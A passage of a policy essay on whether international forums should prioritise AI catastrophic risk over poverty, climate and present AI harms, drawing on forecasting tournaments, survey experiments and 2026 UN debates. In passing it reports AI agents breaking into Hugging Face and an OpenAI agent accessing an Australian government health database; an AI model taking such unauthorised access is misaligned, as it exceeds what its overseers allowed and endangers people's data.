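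AI rises 25 places between the World Economic Forum's (WEF's) two lists, more than any other risk. The WEF suggests that respondents saw harm from AI as fairly distant, or counted it under misinformation or armed conflict. Critical change to the Earth's natural systems also rises, from 24th to 3rd, so AI is not the only risk that respondents consider grave but not yet pressing.

The same respondents ranked AI eighth when the WEF asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Only 4% chose it, but most risks received fewer votes. A small group of worried respondents can raise a risk's rank on this question, while its average severity score depends on everyone who rates it.

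Rankings can also exaggerate small differences. The United Nations gave AI an importance score of 31.0 and large-scale war 32.6, on a list where scores range from 23.4 to 37.2. If a few respondents had been slightly more worried about AI, it might have ranked several places higher.

Neither survey covered transformative AI specifically. The UN's category included AI and other frontier technologies, with inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples of harm. Neither list has a separate entry for extreme poverty, although the WEF mentions persistent poverty in its definition of inequality. Surveys of what might go wrong are poorly suited to a problem that has existed throughout history, so poverty's absence from the top places is weak evidence about its importance.

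The surveys were also out of date by the time of the Dublin meeting. The UN published its answers more than a year after collecting them, and the WEF finished its survey ten months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The number of technological risks in the WEF's ten-year top ten rose from one in 2022, "adverse tech advances", to three in 2026, according to its *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026).

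### What forecasters expect

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another over several months. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

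Experts and superforecasters also ranked the dangers differently. AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 12%, while nuclear experts put the chance of one caused by nuclear war at 8%. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the more likely cause, at 4% compared with about 2% for AI. A forum's top priority could therefore depend on which group it consulted.

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of its shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares 38 forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four tests of AI progress an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable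 electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50. AI may therefore be more urgent than these forecasters thought, and climate change may be harder to solve.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so their accuracy gives little reason to trust one group over the other. The institute also found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the danger by 2100.

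In the panel's 2026 forecasts, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if it advances quickly, and about 30% if progress is slow. Some panelists thought AI would be involved in almost any future catastrophe, while others still saw nuclear war and pandemics as large separate dangers. Catastrophic risk here excludes poverty and any disaster that kills less than a tenth of humanity, so these shares don't measure how much of today's harm AI causes.

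### The case for giving AI priority

People who favor prioritizing AI risk point out that some failures might be irreversible. Governments could study their mistakes after Covid-19 and prepare for the next pandemic, but humanity could not do the same after extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes a 2023 statement in which prominent AI scientists and other public figures asked for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, though they did not ask for it to rank above them.

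People disagree enormously about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried group put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, this would imply an average of about 22 million expected deaths a year on the worried group's estimate and 130,000 on the sceptics'. The first figure is more than four times the number of young children who die each year, while the second is below the roughly 160,000 deaths from armed conflict and other organised violence in 2024.

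The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a collapse in human well-being. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about urgency. Many sceptics expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond.

Surveys of researchers fall between these extremes, but their results depend on who answers and how the organisers summarise the answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, but a minority with very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% when asked a similar question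 beforehand.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on definitions as much as timeline forecasts do. Saeri and colleagues count as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, severe damage to democracy or privacy, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost in 2005. Their experts gave dangerous AI capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a milder event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Its median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these gives only about 15%, although the milder event should be more likely. Some of the gap may arise because Saeri and colleagues include damage to democracy and privacy and report a mean rather than a median.

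Another argument for prioritizing AI risk is that few people work on it. A thousand more specialists would nearly double the workforce that McAleese counted, but would barely change the number of people working on climate change. The UN survey gives this argument weaker support, since respondents did not think AI was unusually neglected. They rated international institutions' preparedness at 4.1 out of 7 for AI, 4.2 for a new pandemic and 4.8 for climate change.

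More people working on AI risk would help only if they had something useful to do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt the race. The treaty would have to cover every relevant company and government, but some people who expect AI to become very powerful want their own country to build it first. By contrast, health ministers may disagree about how to pay for bed nets, but they all want less malaria.

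The lack of a remedy can also be a reason to pay for research. When scientists identified HIV in 1983, doctors had no effective treatment. Governments funded research, and by 1996 combinations of drugs were saving many patients' lives. AI safety research might not succeed in the same way, but governments can support it without first agreeing on a treaty.

A third argument is that the chance to act on AI may disappear soon, while governments will still be able to fight poverty in 20 years. Critics reply that they will not be able to help the children who die in the meantime. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the most effective ones save a life for about $5,000. At that rate, $100 million would save about 20,000 people. An AI programme with the same budget would match this if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed 830 million people by:

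20,000 / 830,000,000 ≈ 0.0024 percentage points

Nobody could measure whether the programme had reached that bar, even though it may seem very low. Charities can test whether bed nets work in trials, but no similar trial could show that the risk had fallen from 2% to 1.9976%. Someone who wants measured results will therefore choose the nets, though people who trust expert judgement may still prefer the AI programme.

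AI could also make almost every other problem better or worse. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists event at the Capitol warned that future systems might help people without expert training make biological weapons and might speed up military research. AI could therefore increase the danger of both pandemics and war. But it could also help researchers develop vaccines or improve health care in poor countries, so slowing it down might cause some deaths while preventing others. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask its panel about AI's benefits next.

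Other problems have wide effects too. Respondents to the UN survey considered geopolitical tension the most connected risk, while WEF respondents chose inequality. Less hostility between the United States and China might help with climate change, war and AI. If wide effects were enough to justify priority, diplomacy would deserve it at least as much as AI safety.

### Small chances of vast harm

Some arguments for prioritising AI depend on the number of people who might live in the future. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a future with at least 10¹⁶ human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸, would then save:

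10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is 100 million lives on average, far more than any vaccination campaign could save. By the same reasoning, a government should give up vaccination to fund any project that has a tiny chance of protecting the distant future. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes outweigh everything else. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and promises an enormous benefit in return. However much the victim doubts him, the stranger can promise a benefit large enough to make up for the doubt.

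The case for prioritising near-term AI risk does not have to rely on such small numbers. Even the sceptics' 0.12% is about one chance in 830, and regulators in other fields take much less likely events seriously. For example, a common international target for existing nuclear reactors is no more than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation. The earlier comparison with malaria also used only the number of people alive today.

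The objection is stronger when applied to a particular measure. A 2% risk of catastrophe is not tiny, but a single UN resolution might change it by only one part in a million, and nobody could be sure that the resolution would lower the risk rather than raise it. Strict limits in one country, for instance, could make AI safer or could move its development to a less careful country. Multiplying such a guess by 10¹⁶ future lives produces an enormous number but doesn't make the guess more reliable.

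Suppose 1,000 measures would each lower a 2% risk by 0.002 percentage points. Together they would eliminate the risk, but a government that judged them separately, and ignored any change too small for evidence to support, would reject every one. It could avoid this by assessing related measures as a package and by preferring those that also bring measurable benefits, such as better defences against hacking. It could also limit how much of its budget goes to projects whose results nobody can check.

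### Whether forums have to rank

International organisations usually work on different problems at the same time. The World Health Organization works on pandemics, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and governments negotiate about the climate every year. The UN now has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, and the World Economic Forum has a council on AGI. These AI bodies can work without taking staff from malaria programmes. The Security Council can also add a discussion of AI to its calendar with little effect on its other work, provided that it does not displace another meeting.

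A treaty or a large budget, however, needs the attention of ministers and heads of government, who have much less time. In Dublin, the leaders had to fit AI around peace talks over Ukraine. Respondents to the UN survey, who deal with international institutions, also named the lack of priorities as one of the main barriers to joint action, along with mistrust and weak accountability.

Some measures help with several problems, so officials can support them without agreeing on which danger is greatest. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which would make it harder to start a pandemic with or without help from AI. A reliable channel between Washington and Beijing for discussing AI accidents could also stop a military incident from turning into a war.

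Even when governments have to divide money or staff, they do not need to give everything to the problem they rank highest. The first ten AI specialists in a ministry might find serious gaps in its plans, while the next hundred would probably find fewer. A government could rank climate change or poverty well above AI and still get more from hiring those ten specialists than from adding ten people to a department that already employs thousands.

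## Whether attention to future AI displaces present harms and poorer countries' concerns

Some critics worry that government AI specialists will spend too much time on systems that do not exist yet, and too little on discrimination, job losses, children's safety and unequal access to AI. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers, though its committee accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

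### What counts as displacement

Talk of imminent AGI displaces attention to present harms if a forum gives those harms less time, money or expertise than it would have without such talk. A fall in their share of the agenda does not prove this. Suppose a forum spends ten hours a year on AI, eight of them on present harms. If it then devotes six of the ten hours to warnings about AGI, present harms get four at most. But if it responds to the warnings by spending 30 hours on AI, ten of them on present harms, their share falls from 80% to 33% even though they get two more hours than before.

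Attention to AI at the UN has clearly grown. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Many speakers raised control, accountability and fair access, so AGI has not simply taken over a fixed amount of speaking time. But mentioning AI in a speech takes a government almost no effort, while few people can test a model or draft a rule. Work on AGI could still draw those people away from present harms, even if every leader talks about both.

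### What the survey experiments found

The most direct evidence is about the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

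Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read only about AI's immediate dangers or only about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

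If the headlines about existential risk distracted people from present harms, those who read them should have given these harms lower ratings. The table shows how the headlines changed those ratings.

| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
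| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase in February was clearly significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of these would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). They therefore also report results with a stricter correction, and the other changes in the table were not significant after this correction.

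The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that supports the critics, and it just missed the corrected significance threshold. If the effect were real, reading about extinction would have made people see bias or job losses as less serious by comparison. But the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Calculated from the reported p-value of 0.45, June's 95% confidence interval is about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely among the June participants.

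The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both February and June. But participants in June still considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make people stop caring about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about policy forums. The ratings did not force a choice, so participants could worry more about everything, but a minister cannot send the same expert to two meetings at once. Participants also read five short texts once, while officials may hear about AGI every week for years. Public opinion may also have changed since 2024. By autumn 2026, 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival,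 according to the data scientist David Shor, quoted in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*.

### Evidence from institutions

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, calls the displacement claim "contested". It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms. The review treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

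Researchers could begin to test whether attention to future AI displaces present harms by tracking what AI guidelines cover. *Worldwide AI ethics* sorted 200 sets of guidelines by whether they dealt mainly with short-term problems, mainly with long-term ones, or with both. Repeating this every year would show whether present harms were getting less attention in official texts, but not why, because a forum might drop discrimination from its agenda after a change of government or under pressure from industry. Researchers would also need to compare forums that heard warnings about AGI with similar ones that did not, and to measure changes in staff and budgets as well as in the texts.

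The claim that attention to future AI displaces present harms does not fit the AI summits well, because catastrophic risk received less attention there over time even as company leaders talked more about AGI. Interest in investment and growth may draw more attention away from present harms than concern about future AI does, and it can crowd out discussion of both discrimination and extinction.

### Whether AI companies benefit

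Some critics go further and say that AI companies talk about AGI because it keeps regulators away from their current products. *AGI Hype*, an online forum post, sets out this reasoning by considering each combination of whether AGI arrives and whether governments aim their policies at AGI or at existing AI.

If AGI arrives, it is unclear how AI companies would fare under either rules for existing AI or rules for AGI, since their business models might not survive. The choice of policy therefore matters to them mainly if AGI does not arrive. In that case, rules for existing AI would limit their power, while rules for AGI would let them profit from ordinary products with few restrictions. A company that cares only about profit should want governments to concentrate on AGI and neglect copyright, transparency and the concentration of power.

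This argument assumes that policies aimed at AGI place little burden on today's products. That would be true of some policies, such as a treaty that applied only above a capability level nobody had reached. But licensing or mandatory testing before release would affect the next model a company wanted to sell. The post also acknowledges that an analysis of incentives cannot prove anyone's intentions.

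David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, makes almost the opposite accusation. The Nation quotes his claim that Anthropic is running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, the company wants more regulation because rules can protect established companies from new competitors. For example, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford a $50 million licence that most start-ups could not.

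Companies could gain in both ways, but the two accusations imply different behaviour. Companies that wanted to delay rules would probably ask for measures that take effect only once AGI is close. At the Security Council in September, Amodei asked for common standards for testing models, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Altman also called for incident reporting and standards for measuring risk (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). These measures could apply to models already on sale, so they fit Sacks's accusation better. But they would do little about copyright, biased hiring software or wages, so companies may still prefer safety rules that interfere least with how they make money, which would be a weaker version of the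 first accusation.

The companies have money at stake. In September, Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?* discussed their warnings alongside reports that Anthropic planned to sell $100 billion worth of shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion. A warning that a product might take over the world also suggests that the product is powerful. But Jacob Coxon gave a similar warning when he resigned from Anthropic that month, and a researcher who leaves a company has less reason to advertise it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for hardly questioning his claims and for assuming that people who make AI must know best. The criticism is fair even if Coxon was sincere, since someone can sincerely believe a bad forecast.

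Warnings have also exposed the companies to more scrutiny. Anthropic opened its internal data to METR, whose report embarrassed the company. Stanciuc reports that Bengio told the Security Council that the companies themselves admit to catastrophic risks, and used this to argue for licensing. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the companies to keep their promise to let governments see what they were doing. Even Trump, who has called the dangers a "hoax", told the General Assembly that his administration would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice.

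It is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the summer's break-ins, which would have attracted investigators anyway. But if the companies were talking about AGI to avoid oversight, this had not worked very well by late 2026.

### Who briefed the Security Council

Three of the four outside speakers at that Council meeting ran AI companies, and Bengio was the fourth. A former OECD official objects in IPS Journal that, apart from member states' representatives, no women spoke and neither did anyone from the global South or civil society. The Council could easily have invited Maria Ressa, who chairs the UN's scientific panel with Bengio. The former official also complains that the briefing concentrated on how to fix the technology and left out AI's effects on work and inequality.

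Member states are an important exception. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the same meeting that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that AI should not become a "rich countries' and rich people's game", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. However, China is itself the second-largest AI power, and Fu was criticising the United States. Miliband mentioned jobs, child protection and the global South in his speech, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

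But these were brief remarks in reply to the invited speakers, who had already described the problem. A labour economist or an expert on online abuse might have led ministers to ask different questions. The choice of speakers affects what the Council hears. At its debate on AI a year earlier, one invited expert pressed for models that reflect more languages and cultures (UN News, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, 2025).

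Defenders of the Security Council meeting have a good argument for its subject, though not for its choice of speakers. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* said the meeting was about how a loss of control over AI could threaten the security of states, which falls "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". Labour law is outside that mandate, so a narrow Council meeting displaces attention to jobs and inequality only if governments then neglect them elsewhere, for example in the General Assembly or the International Labour Organization.

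That reply does not work for AI that armies already use. The Nation points to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to draw up lists of people to kill, according to a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems only helped analysts. Whichever account is right, the case concerns war and civilian deaths, so it is much closer to the Council's usual work than a future loss of control over AI. The Nation argues that speculation about AI escaping control makes it easier to avoid discussing the harm done by AI that does exactly what people tell it. The Council could not use its mandate to justify taking up the first subject but not the second.

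### What poorer countries ask for

At the General Assembly, leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America mostly asked for a fair share of AI's benefits and a say in its rules. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, said AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services if governed well, but could displace workers and leave developing countries dependent on others if governed badly. These hopes and fears concern the next few years and do not depend on what happens with AGI.

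The possible gains are uncertain. The World Bank said in August that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on electricity, internet connections and skills. The International Monetary Fund was far more cautious, estimating in July that AI could make Sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger over ten years in the right circumstances. That is about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would be welcome but not transform the region.

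Computing power is one of the largest gaps between countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General Guterres has called public support for AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" beside private spending on AI infrastructure. More than 20 countries back his proposal for a network to help build that capacity.

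Cheap hardware alone would not be enough. The panel describes a programme in India that used AI to screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and saved thousands from blindness. It worked because clinics could already give patients follow-up treatment. Where clinics can't do that, people screened with the same software might only learn that they are going blind.

Many countries also have little part in making the rules. The panel cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in the major discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A speech to the General Assembly does little for a government that has nobody to send to the negotiations that follow. Displacement is probably a greater danger for such governments than for large ones. If a country has only one diplomat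 who follows technology, a week of talks on loss of control may leave nobody to represent it on access to computing power.

More attention to present harms might not help poorer countries if it goes to harms measured in rich ones. The panel notes that studies of AI's economic effects concentrate on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. Employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. A minister could learn little from either result about street traders or people who work without a contract. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly argues that neither visions of apocalypse nor the usual list of immediate harms describes AI's dangers to the global South well.

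### Severe risks to countries without AI industries

The same paper criticises wealthy people and institutions for trying to reduce future suffering while ignoring "actual suffering", although it accepts that existential risks deserve some attention. A strong argument against seeing these risks as mainly a concern of the rich is that a country without an AI industry can still suffer from an AI disaster, and may be less able to protect itself. The panel says that the global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, so safeguards that work in California may fail in East Africa.

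An invented example shows why such countries might want more caution than the leading AI powers. Suppose a new AI system would bring the world $1 trillion in gains but also carry a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $500 billion, so the world as a whole comes out ahead on average.

| | Share of gains | Share of damage | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI power | 75%, or $750 billion | 25%, or $125 billion | +$625 billion |
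| Small country without AI companies | 0.1%, or $1 billion | 1%, or $5 billion | −$4 billion |

The leading power has good reason to go ahead, and it alone can decide, even though the small country has good reason to object. In theory, paying the small country more than $4 billion would solve the problem, but no such arrangement exists, and money would be of little use after a catastrophe that killed most of the population.

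Guterres compared AI with climate change and said that developing countries should have an equal voice on both. Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". But giving more countries a voice would not necessarily shift the agenda away from AGI. Some governments might use that voice to demand data centres and others to demand a slowdown, and the same government might reasonably want both.

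### Measures that serve both agendas

Independent testing is the clearest example of a measure that can reduce both present and future harms. According to the panel, companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Medicines and aircraft, by contrast, go through independent assessment. An outside laboratory with proper access to a model could check whether the model helps people build weapons, and whether it gives children dangerous advice or treats job applicants differently by race.

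A testing laboratory would look for present harms and for problems that affect poorer countries only if it were instructed to. If it concentrated on weapons and loss of control, it would miss biased answers, and if it tested only in English, it would miss failures in Swahili. The former OECD official therefore wants evaluations to cover AI's effects on people, and also wants compulsory risk registers. The panel cites AI-assisted fraud that uses mobile money and a local language as an example of what current safeguards might miss.

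Incident reporting has similar advantages. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A privacy regulator and a researcher who studies loss of control would both want to know how that happened. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep databases of AI incidents, and EU law will require providers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents.

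How governments define an incident will largely determine whom an incident-reporting system helps. The notification system that Washington and Beijing discussed would cover incidents serious enough to affect national security, so it would leave out a case in which a welfare office's software wrongly stopped thousands of payments. A very broad definition would include that case, but regulators might then miss a few early signs of lost control among thousands of complaints. They could handle this by asking for a short report on every incident and a full investigation of the most serious or unusual ones.

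Poorer countries would need their own staff to use either measure. At the New Delhi summit, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank argued that developing countries needed help early enough to build safety into AI systems before using them widely, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that rules have no practical effect unless an agency enforces them. A regional testing institute could train people who would otherwise move abroad, adapt tests to local languages, and give the region's governments independent advice in negotiations on advanced AI.

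The two agendas conflict more over models that anyone can download. These models let a country keep sensitive data at home and adapt AI to its own languages, and the developer cannot later cut off access. But users can remove the safeguards. A ban on downloading the most capable models might make a severe attack less likely while leaving poorer countries more dependent on American and Chinese companies. Governments could soften the effect by guaranteeing those countries cheap access to hosted models and computing power, but a supplier could withdraw that access in a dispute.
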